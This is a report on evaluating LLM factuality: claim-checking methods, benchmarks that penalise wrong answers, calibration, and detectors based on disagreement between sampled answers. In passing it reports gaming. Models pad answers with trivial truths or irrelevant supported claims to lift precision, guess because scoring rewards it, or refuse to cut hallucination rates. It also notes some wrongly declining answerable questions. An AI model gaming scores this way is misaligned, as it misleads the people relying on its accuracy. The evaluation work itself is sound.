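ElementCheck keeps sentences whole unless they are complicated. It maps the links between the people, places and things in a sentence, and checks the links separately only if the map is disconnected or contains a long chain. On 2,468 sentences that both methods covered, ElementCheck and VeriScore each had a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on each class) of 0.74 at separating supported from unsupported sentences. Evaluators can therefore avoid much of the arbitrariness of splitting sentences without losing accuracy, but they are unlikely to gain much.

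### Missing evidence and the choice of source

Song and colleagues had human annotators check 320 claims against search results. The results supported 176 claims, contradicted 9, and were inconclusive for the other 135. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so only 9 of the 144 "unsupported" claims had evidence against them. If the supported claims are all true and the contradicted ones are all false, the share of claims that are true could be anywhere from 55% to 97%.

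Some of these claims are too vague to check, while others are specific but obscure. For example, Song and colleagues searched at length but found no evidence for or against the claim that Japanese people encountered stuffed tigers before the Meiji era. A model may therefore look less accurate than it is when it writes about obscure subjects. In the FActScore study, ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the least known. Models do know less about obscure people, but some of the drop may occur because those people's Wikipedia pages are less detailed.

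A second, targeted search can help more than retrieving more text. In a test of ElementCheck without its sentence map, Wang and colleagues increased the number of search results from 10 to 20, and balanced accuracy fell from 55.3% to 53.9%. Using text from full web pages lowered it to 51.1%, close to guessing. A second search for the unresolved parts of a sentence raised balanced accuracy to 70.5%, but still caught only 52% of unsupported sentences, up from 16%.

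Evaluators could also report contradicted and inconclusive claims separately, which would be more transparent, but automatic checkers are not good at telling them apart. With three possible verdicts, balanced accuracy on the shared sentences was 0.57 for ElementCheck and 0.52 for VeriScore, compared with 0.33 for guessing. A buyer who needs to know how many claims are false should have people check a sample of the inconclusive ones.

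The choice of source matters as well as the amount of evidence. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce five methods of training models to be more factual. Changing the evidence source, the value of K or the judge model each affected the scores more than any of the training methods did. When they applied all five methods to one base model and scored the results the same way, they found almost no significant improvement over the untrained model. Some of their training runs were much smaller than the originals, so the methods may work better than this suggests. That limitation casts less doubt on the finding about measurement, which means that precision scores from two companies are not comparable unless both used the same source, splitter and judge. Using a common setup makes a comparison fair, although every model is then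 checked against evidence with the same gaps.

### Dates, places and disputes

The statement that Paris hosted the latest Summer Olympics is true in October 2026 and will become false when Los Angeles hosts the Games in 2028. An evaluator who saves the answer now and rechecks it against the live web in 2029 will mark it wrong. An evaluator who instead uses a frozen copy of today's web would mark a correct answer from 2029 as unsupported. Evaluators can avoid both errors by recording when the model gave each answer and checking it against evidence from that date. This makes results repeatable, but someone has to keep updating the collection of evidence for new tests.

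Whether a claim is true can also depend on place. "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in Britain and false in the United States. VeriScore's claims are supposed to include the relevant time and place, and for question answering its splitter also sees the user's question, which helps if the question names a place. If neither the question nor the answer does, the verdict depends on which country's pages the search engine returns, so a test should specify a default country and date.

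Disputed facts are harder to check because there may be no single correct verdict. FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably disagree about whether the source supports a claim, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues accept that it is unsuitable for debatable questions or for sources that often conflict. VeriScore treats a claim with evidence on both sides as inconclusive and therefore unsupported, and ElementCheck does much the same. As a result, a model that takes one side of a real scientific dispute gets the same mark as one that invents a fact.

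Such cases made up only 7 of the 320 claims in VeriScore's sample, but they would be common in a test about history or nutrition. Counting them separately would at least distinguish them from invented claims. An evaluator can also check whether an answer describes the dispute correctly, since "historians disagree about the cause" is itself a claim that evidence can support. The American procurement memo calls for this kind of answer when good sources disagree. Such answers are hard to check from search snippets, though, because the evidence for a disagreement is often spread across several documents.

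### True but trivial claims

A model can raise its precision by adding statements that are almost certain to be true. *Core* (2024) describes two ways to do this: making vague claims that hold for nearly any subject, and repeating a well-known fact in different words. If 8 of an answer's 10 claims are supported and the model adds 10 trivial truths, precision rises from 0.80 to 0.90. F1@K, which was meant to reward useful detail, rises even more, from 0.53 to 0.90 when K is 20.

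*Core* proposes counting only claims that are informative and not repeated. Repeats are fairly easy to remove, but what counts as informative depends on the reader. Filtering can also remove too much. Song and colleagues found that SAFE's relevance check discarded claims worth checking.

Amatya and colleagues found that removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 percentage points for every method that gave long answers. In the human version of FActScore, annotators label these claims irrelevant, and the claims stay in the denominator, which lowers the score. About one in six of PerplexityAI's facts were irrelevant, often because it had copied search results barely related to the question. The automatic version checks only whether each fact is true, so it counts a true statement about the wrong subject as correct.

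The problem gets worse when developers train a model to raise its score. The training method FactGRPO rewards a model for each claim that the evidence supports, whether or not the claim answers the question. After Amatya and colleagues trained a model this way, 36% of its biographies contained supported but irrelevant claims.

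## Asking questions with known answers and penalising wrong guesses

Claim checking scores each model on whatever it wrote, and the number of claims depends on the checker. An evaluator can avoid both problems by asking every model the same short questions, each with a single known answer. This method needs only the text a model returns, but a score on short factual questions is weak evidence of how accurate the model is in essays, summaries or long conversations.

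A response to such a question is correct, wrong or an abstention. SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024, shows how much depends on the scoring of abstentions. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, report these results for two OpenAI models:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
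| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. But for every extra correct answer it gave, it also gave about 12 extra wrong ones.

### Three ways to score an abstention

Researchers count an abstention as an error, exclude it, or give it zero points and subtract points for wrong answers. The table shows the SimpleQA results scored each way. The scores in the last row include a penalty of one point per wrong answer.

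| Treatment of abstentions | Formula | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counted as errors (accuracy) | correct / all questions | 20.6% | 16.0% |
| Excluded | correct / questions attempted | 21.1% | 43.5% |
| Scored zero | (correct − wrong) / all questions | −56.2% | −4.8% |

o4-mini leads only on accuracy. But excluding abstentions would give a score of 100% to a model that answered one question correctly and declined the other 4,325. SimpleQA therefore also uses an F-score, the harmonic mean of the first two rows, which is 20.9% for o4-mini and 23.4% for GPT-5-mini. Like F1@K, the F-score can reward guessing. GPT-5-mini would raise its F-score on average with any extra answer that had more than about a 12% chance of being right.

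*Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) uses a less common scoring method, counting an abstention as correct if the model had no good basis for an answer. In one of its tests, abstaining was the right response to all 100 questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%. A separate 50-question test also included answerable questions, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrongly declined 10% of them. This method works only if the test mixes answerable and unanswerable questions and someone decides in advance which are which. Deciding is easy if the evaluator supplies the evidence, but much harder if the model answers from memory, because an outsider does not know what it learned in training.

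### Why models guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute guessing to both the statistics of pretraining and how evaluators score the finished model.

Assume, generously, that all the text a model learns to imitate in pretraining is true. Kalai and colleagues compare the task of generating a valid statement with the task of classifying statements as valid or not. Their classification test consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of false ones drawn at random. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible false statements, and rejects it otherwise. The theorem links the two error rates:

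generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the gap between how often the model generates statements above the probability threshold and how often such statements occur in the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small.

The proof considers the two mistakes a classifier can make. If it accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the statement's weight in the test. If it rejects a valid statement, the model gives that statement a low probability. A calibrated model generates low-probability statements about as often as they occur in the training distribution. But false statements far outnumber valid ones, so valid ones can account for only a little of what the model generates at low probability, and the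 rest is false.

For example, a question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong responses and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is about 0.5%. If a calibrated model misclassifies 10% of the test statements about birthdays, at least 19% of the responses it generates to such questions will be false.

For facts that follow no pattern, Kalai and colleagues show that the hallucination rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, and these appear many times. The share of facts seen once is an estimate of how much is missing from the training data, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, proved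 an earlier version that did not cover prompts or abstentions.

The full bound includes a correction for the size of the training set. With a million training examples, the correction subtracts about 12 percentage points, which would reduce the 20% to about 8%. With 100 million, it subtracts only 1.5 points. The rule is therefore much more informative for large training sets than for small ones.

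Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* explains to a general audience. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial system that never hallucinates: it looks up a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic with a calculator, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. This system is badly calibrated in the theorem's sense because it doesn't imitate the training text. After pretraining, developers therefore have to train a model to abstain, and whether they do depends partly on how evaluators score abstentions.

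If a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for anything else, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than an abstention. Even a randomly guessed birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten benchmarks used on popular leaderboards in mid-2025 and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its marking guide may rank an abstention below a fair answer that contains factual errors. Web search does not remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still scores higher on average than abstaining when the search fails.

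The mathematics in this part of the argument is sound, but it does not show how much of the guessing in real models comes from benchmarks. Developers choose their own training rewards and could penalize errors even if leaderboards do not. Some evidence suggests that such rewards work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for saying "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. This result does not show whether a change in leaderboard scoring would lead developers to train this way.

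### From a confidence threshold to a penalty

An evaluator who wants to discourage guessing has to decide how much a wrong answer should cost. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. A model with probability p of being right expects to score

p − (1 − p) × L

by answering. This is above zero when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence threshold t, the evaluator sets L/(1 + L) equal to t, which gives

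L = t / (1 − t)

The table shows what a model can expect from answering at two levels of confidence.

| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at 50% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4.0 | −1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.75, a model should abstain if it is 50% confident and answer if it is 80% confident. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a wrong answer at this threshold as 2. An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for an abstention and none for an error.

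Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, used in India's engineering entrance exam and formerly in the American SAT. Students are told the penalty before these exams, but in most benchmarks that penalize errors, the model is not.

### Telling the model the penalty

The 2026 version of the argument, published in *Nature*, adds an experiment on what Kalai and colleagues call open rubrics, which are questions that include their own scoring rule. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, with and without a simple method for reducing hallucinations. In this method, the model answers twice, judges whether its answers are consistent, and abstains if they aren't.

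When the questions did not mention scoring, the method reduced the accuracy of all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, although its net score with a one-point penalty rose from 5% to 28%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that prevented many errors. When the questions stated the rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less striking because models were told never to abstain in that condition, so Kalai and colleagues replaced the consistency check with a step that picked the better of the two answers.

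Stating the rule also reversed the ranking of the two smaller OpenAI models. When told to guess if unsure, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8% of the questions correctly and o4-mini 20.2%. GPT-5-mini had scored lower than o4-mini on ordinary accuracy because it declined more questions.

Even so, the models were overconfident. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so a model that declined every question would have scored higher. At a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) describes a harsher test, in which 11 leading models are told that they can lose as many as 100 points for a wrong answer. With a 100-point penalty, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident.

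But chatbot users rarely state a penalty, and Kalai and colleagues accept that questions without one are closer to real use. Open rubrics measure whether a model can adjust its caution to a stated penalty. A buyer who wants to know how cautious the model is by default still needs a test whose questions don't state one.

### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, built a factual benchmark that deducts one point for each wrong answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes its 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics across business, health, law, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. An automated system that uses GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy for current models. Models have to answer from memory, without searching. They are told that admitting ignorance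 is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how large the penalty is.

A judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash at launch, marks each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Two of the benchmark's measures are:

- Omniscience Index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when a model gives as many wrong answers as correct ones. Because L is 1, the threshold is 1/(1 + 1), or 50%, so a model gets the best possible index by answering whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong.

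The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly, not by the total number of questions. GPT-5, on its high reasoning setting, had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%, so about 49% of its responses were wrong (81% of the remaining 61%). This gives an index of about −10.

At launch in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest index of the 36 models, at 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a hallucination rate of 26%. Its index was therefore about −6, ahead of GPT-5 on its high setting, even though GPT-5 got more than twice as many questions right. Haiku's ranking makes sense for a product that passes declined questions to a search tool, but much less sense for one with no other source of answers.

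Scores have risen a lot since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, drops questions that had become too easy and calls the index the "net score". Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Most models score lower on v1.1 than on the old version, so the rise from 4.8 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

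Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream leaderboards to stop rewarding guesses because they thought separate hallucination tests would get too little attention. In a step towards this, version 4.0 of Artificial Analysis's main ranking included a test of recalling facts without guessing, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

Google DeepMind's SimpleQA Verified is a set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions with corrected answers and fewer near-duplicates. Its FACTS suite tests answers from memory as well as answers that rely on web search, images or a supplied document. The part with supplied documents measures faithfulness to the document rather than factuality, so an average over the whole suite mixes the two.

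### The right penalty depends on the use

An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift, so no single penalty suits both. The choice of penalty affects the current ranking. The published figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly, and that Gemini 4 Carbon answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. The table rescores both models with different penalties.

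| Penalty per error | Implied threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 18 |

Fable 5.1 scores higher when the penalty is below about 0.54, which corresponds to a threshold of 35%, and Carbon scores higher above that. A journalist looking for leads to check might reasonably prefer Fable 5.1, and a pharmacist should prefer Carbon. The rows for high penalties are only approximate, since either model might decline more questions if it were told that errors would be penalised heavily.

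Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could deduct half a point per error, which would make these two models' scores almost equal. A better solution is to publish each model's shares of correct, partially correct, wrong and declined responses, so that buyers can apply their own penalty. Kalai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from different reasoning, and recommend testing each model across a range of stated penalties.

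All of these scores treat every wrong answer as equally bad, and they handle hedged answers crudely. The AA-Omniscience marking guide includes a question about who first proposed a thought experiment about fake barns. The sample response is an admission of not knowing, followed by two suggestions, Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The guide marks this response as not attempted, even though Ginet is correct and a user would have found the response helpful.

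### Calibration error and the Brier score

Evaluators can ask for a confidence level with every answer and measure calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and its rate of correct answers. To compute calibration error, an evaluator groups answers with similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better for both measures. Stated confidence can also be used to detect errors in individual answers.

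In this invented example, three models each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% on the six correct answers, 10% on the four wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| C | 95% on every answer | 0.35 | 0.36 |

Model A has perfect calibration, but its confidence does not help in deciding which answers to trust. Model B is slightly underconfident when right and slightly overconfident when wrong, but its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score reflects this difference, while calibration error does not.

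Neither measure counts errors. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Its Brier score would also be a perfect zero. A model that always answers correctly with 0% confidence never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration error. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, reports calibration error as a possible sign of hallucination, so readers should check that error against accuracy.

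Kalai and colleagues propose a test of calibration that does not require a model to state its confidence as a number. The evaluator asks the same questions at several stated confidence thresholds and checks the answers the model chooses to give. At a threshold of 75%, at least three quarters of those answers should be right. This suits output-only evaluation because it measures how the model acts on its uncertainty, not how well it can express that uncertainty.

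### Scoring well by refusing

A model that declined every AA-Omniscience question would score zero on the index, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 at launch. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but note that even the most cautious real model attempted 42% of the questions. The leading models now score around 50, so a model that refused every question would no longer be competitive.

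A model can easily lower its hallucination rate by refusing to answer. Before version 1.1, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, as having the lowest rate, at 1%. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Grok 4.20 trails Gemini and GPT-5.4 by a wide margin* reported that Grok 4.20 had set a record of 22%, while scoring 9 points below the leaders on general capability. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate but is not among the top three on net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. A vendor that advertises a low hallucination rate should therefore have to report the model's accuracy on the same test.

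### Leaked questions

Leaked questions distort a net score more than they distort accuracy. If a model memorizes the answer to a question it would otherwise have got wrong, its count of correct answers rises by one, but its net score rises by one point plus the penalty it avoids. The net score therefore rises by two points if the penalty is 1, and by four if the penalty is 3.

Artificial Analysis publishes only a tenth of the original questions and keeps the rest private. For version 1.1, it compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.991, and models did 0.2 points worse on the public questions on average, so there is no sign that the models had memorized those questions. The high correlation is weaker evidence than the small average difference, because the correlation would stay high even if every model gained the same amount from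 leaked questions.

In the original version, Jackson and colleagues chose the public questions so that models' scores on them would match their scores on the full set. If Artificial Analysis did the same for version 1.1, the close match at launch was partly a result of that selection, and leakage would show up only in models trained after the questions became public. Private questions can also leak, because an evaluator has to send them to a company's servers to test a closed model. Replacing questions regularly takes less work for AA-Omniscience than for benchmarks that people write by hand, because an automated system writes them.

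## Using disagreement between repeated answers as a sign of error

Claim checking needs outside evidence, and a benchmark covers only a fixed set of questions. A company whose chatbot answers thousands of new questions a day often has no reference answers. A third view is that variation in the model's own answers can replace the missing reference, and anyone who can ask the same question ten times can measure it. A model should give the same answer every time if it has learned a fact well, but its answers should differ if it is guessing, because it draws each token at random from several plausible ones.

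Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of a model asked about the target of the drug sotorasib. It sometimes answers "KRAS G12C", which is correct, and sometimes "KRAS G12D", which is wrong. The paper calls answers that are both wrong and arbitrary "confabulations", which are one kind of hallucination. Stable answers are also useful in themselves, but this section considers variation only as a clue to which answers are false.

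### SelfCheckGPT

*SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) applied this idea to long answers from closed models. The model writes a main response with its temperature (the setting that controls randomness) at 0, then 20 more responses to the same prompt at temperature 1. A checker compares each sentence of the main response with each of the other 20 responses.

The most accurate variant uses a language model to check whether each sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the sentence's risk score is the average. If the answer is "no" for 14 of the 20 samples and "yes" for the other 6, the sentence scores 0.70. A variant that needs less computation uses an entailment classifier to estimate how likely each sample is to contradict the sentence. The variant that needs the least computation counts words and treats a sentence as risky if it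 contains a word that rarely appears in the samples.

Manakul and colleagues tested the method on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3. Annotators found errors in 73% of the sentences, and the table gives the PR-AUC for detecting them. The last column gives results for a harder test that counts only completely wrong sentences and excludes passages GPT-3 invented entirely.

| Method | Any error | Completely wrong sentences |
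|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| GPT-3's token probabilities (best version for each test) | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment classifier | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| SelfCheckGPT, language model as checker | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Same checker, comparing with Wikipedia instead of samples | 0.94 | 0.65 |

SelfCheckGPT detected errors better than GPT-3's own token probabilities did, although it needed less access to the model. On the harder test, however, checking against one paragraph of Wikipedia worked better than comparing 20 samples, so disagreement is a good substitute for a search only when no evidence is available. GPT-3 also made far more errors than current models do, so the figures in the middle column are better than a buyer should expect today.

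### Semantic entropy

Comparing answers word by word is misleading because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer. The method of Farquhar and colleagues measures variation in meaning:

1. Sample several answers to the question. They used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each entails the other, given the question. A language model or an entailment classifier decides this.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, which is −Σ p ln p, where p is the probability of each group.

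Suppose ten answers to the question about sotorasib fall into three groups.

| Meaning | Answers | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 6 | 0.6 | 0.31 |
| KRAS G12D | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| EGFR | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| Total | 10 | 1.0 | 0.90 |

The semantic entropy is about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats, the maximum for ten samples. Ten identical answers would give 0, even if all ten were wrong. The score would still be 0.90 if G12D had six answers and G12C three. Semantic entropy therefore flags questions that are risky for the model but doesn't identify the right answer.

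The table uses the "discrete" version of the method, in which p is the share of answers in each group. This version needs only output access. The standard version also needs the model's token probabilities. It multiplies the probabilities of the tokens in each answer, adjusts for length, adds up the results within each group, and rescales the groups so that they sum to 1. If this gave the three groups 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, the entropy would be 0.61 instead of 0.90. The probabilities add information that ten samples can miss. For instance, a wrong answer that the model gives 5% of the time will not appear in 60% of sets of ten. Even so, Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well, so people evaluating a closed model should lose little by using the discrete version.

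Averaged over 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across three model families. But the grouping step sometimes introduces errors. When a model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some answers and "1 October 1998" in others, the method put these in separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

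### Stated confidence

The alternative that takes the least compute is to ask the model how confident it is, which needs at most one extra request. The evaluator can ask for a numerical confidence along with the answer. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities can instead ask whether the answer is true and use the probability the model assigns to "True", a method known as P(True).

Both are usually less accurate than comparing samples. In tests by Farquhar and colleagues, P(True) had an average AUROC of 0.70. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of asking models to rate claims against a supplied source text. Asking for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging five ratings worked better than using one. But averaging loses much of the saving in compute, because five ratings take about as much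 compute as five short samples.

### Errors that a model repeats

The main objection to all methods based on disagreement is that a model can be wrong in the same way every time. It may have learned a common misconception, or it may repeat the same reasoning mistake. Farquhar and colleagues accept that semantic entropy does not help in these cases.

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's main answer is wrong and 15 sampled answers all have the same meaning as it. They counted these errors on trivia and science questions for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

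Disagreement therefore catches a smaller share of errors as models improve. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors on a test and a larger model makes 50, and 20 of each model's errors are self-consistent. A perfect measure of disagreement could find 80% of the small model's errors but only 60% of the larger one's. Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2024 that confabulations were a principal category of error. That may be less true of today's models, though Tan and colleagues tested none as large as the current leading ones.

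They also measured how well several detectors separate each type of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC over four models and two sets of questions.

| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Average token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Semantic entropy was almost certain to do poorly, because it measures variation in meaning and Tan and colleagues selected errors that had none. It often did worse than guessing because some correct answers do vary in meaning, so it rated them as riskier than the errors. The results for the other detectors are more informative, because the way the errors were selected did not force those detectors to fail. Classifiers trained on the models' hidden states also lost accuracy, though they remained well above chance.

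P(True) did worse than semantic entropy on inconsistent errors in all eight comparisons and better on self-consistent errors in seven of them. An evaluator with access to the model's probabilities could therefore gain from using both. An evaluator who sees only the outputs might get a similar benefit from asking the model to state its confidence as a number, but Tan and colleagues did not test that.

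The problem also varies from model to model. *The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A et al., 2026) studied consistency-based detection with four models and three sets of factual questions. The share of cases in what it calls the "hard regime" ranged from 16% to 77% depending on the model, and the same prompt often fell into different regimes for different models. A low disagreement score is much less reassuring for a model at the upper end of that range.

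*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) argues that outside evidence is the most direct remedy for confident errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B with questions about scientists. The model's errors were often confident, and disagreement between repeated answers separated them poorly from correct answers. A checker that received the scientists' complete profiles reached an AUROC of 0.987. The comparison is unequal because the checker was given the facts, but it shows that the errors were easy to recognise when answers were checked against the profiles.

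### Comparing answers between models

If no evidence is available, an evaluator can ask a different model. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Comparing the two models' answers should therefore expose most of the errors that repeated sampling misses. Earlier methods did this by sampling from both models, which required 10 to 20 extra answers per question.

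Tan and colleagues use the other model with less computation. They give it the question and the finished answer, then train a classifier on its hidden states to predict whether the answer is wrong. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a classifier using only Llama-3.1-70B's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.83 for one using Qwen's own. An evaluator could apply this method to a closed model because it requires internal access only to the checking model. The classifier still needs labelled answers for training.

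*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) proposes a method that needs no labels and treats an answer as a likely error if a second model assigns its tokens low probability. The paper claims that no earlier work did this, but Manakul and colleagues tried something very similar in 2023. They used LLaMA-30B's probabilities to check GPT-3's passages, and the simplest version had a PR-AUC of 0.75, barely above the 0.73 expected from guessing. They suggested that a model with a different writing style can assign low probability to ordinary words. This should be less of a problem for short answers than for whole passages.

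Comparing answers from different models can miss errors that the models share. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026), a study of programming errors in the Rust language, found that 55% of hallucinations involving modules (units of code) appeared in the output of at least two models, compared with 25% of other hallucinations. It suggests that the models' training data had the same gaps. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) concludes that agreement between models is weak evidence that an answer is correct, while disagreement is strong evidence that it needs checking. Its example is a wrong translation that had passed as correct and was discovered only because a second model, tried for cost reasons, gave a different result.

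Disagreement also produces false alarms when the checking model is wrong and the tested model is right. In an invented example, the tested model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, giving the same wrong answer each time it is asked. The evaluator flags every question on which the two models disagree.

| Checking model | Errors caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares 10% of the errors; wrong on 10% of the other 900 questions | 90 | 90 | 0.50 |
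| Shares 55% of the errors; wrong on 10% of the other 900 | 45 | 90 | 0.33 |
| Shares 10% of the errors; wrong on 30% of the other 900 | 90 | 270 | 0.25 |

The last row is a particular problem for testing the best models, since every available checking model may be weaker than the one under test. The choice of checking model can also bias a comparison between vendors. If the checking model comes from the same family as one vendor's model, the two are likely to share more errors, and that vendor's model will look safer than it is. An evaluator can reduce this bias by using the same set of checking models, from several different companies, for every vendor.

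### BEACON

Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) describe a hallucination detector in *BEACON*. The detector does not compare answers between models, although the paper's full title includes the phrase "cross-model hallucination detection". All the data come from Mistral-7B, and Bera and colleagues leave tests on other models to future work.

BEACON queries the model up to 30 times for each question. It samples repeated answers, asks for step-by-step reasoning, and rewords the question to see whether the answer changes. It then calculates 31 features from the responses, including semantic entropy, and a trained classifier combines them into one risk score. The full version also uses token probabilities, although Bera and colleagues present BEACON as needing only text.

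Across 7,617 questions from seven datasets, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy alone. But when Bera and colleagues trained and tested it on one dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.75. The smaller training sets may explain part of the drop. Another likely reason is that the share of wrong answers ranged from 27% to 85% across the datasets, so a classifier trained on all of them can do well partly by learning which kinds of question Mistral usually gets wrong. This knowledge would not help a company whose users all ask the same kind of question.

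BEACON does not solve the problem of repeated errors either. On a dataset of unanswerable questions, its AUROC was only 0.56 because Mistral consistently made up answers instead of declining. Bera and colleagues also found that 7 of the 31 features, mostly those based on internal signals such as token probabilities, differed more than threefold on average between Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They expect rescaling the features with 50 to 100 unlabelled examples from each new model to fix most of this, but have not shown that it does.

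### Scoring the claims in a long answer

A long answer usually mixes true and false claims, so a single disagreement score for the whole answer does little to show which claims are false. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) compare several ways of scoring each claim separately. They also develop uqlm, an open-source toolkit that includes all the methods they tested.

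They collected biographies and descriptions of scientific and geographical subjects from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, with ten extra samples for each prompt. The main methods were:

- **Claim-response entailment.** An entailment classifier estimates the probability that each sample supports the claim, and the average is the claim's score. This is close to SelfCheckGPT, but with claims in place of sentences.
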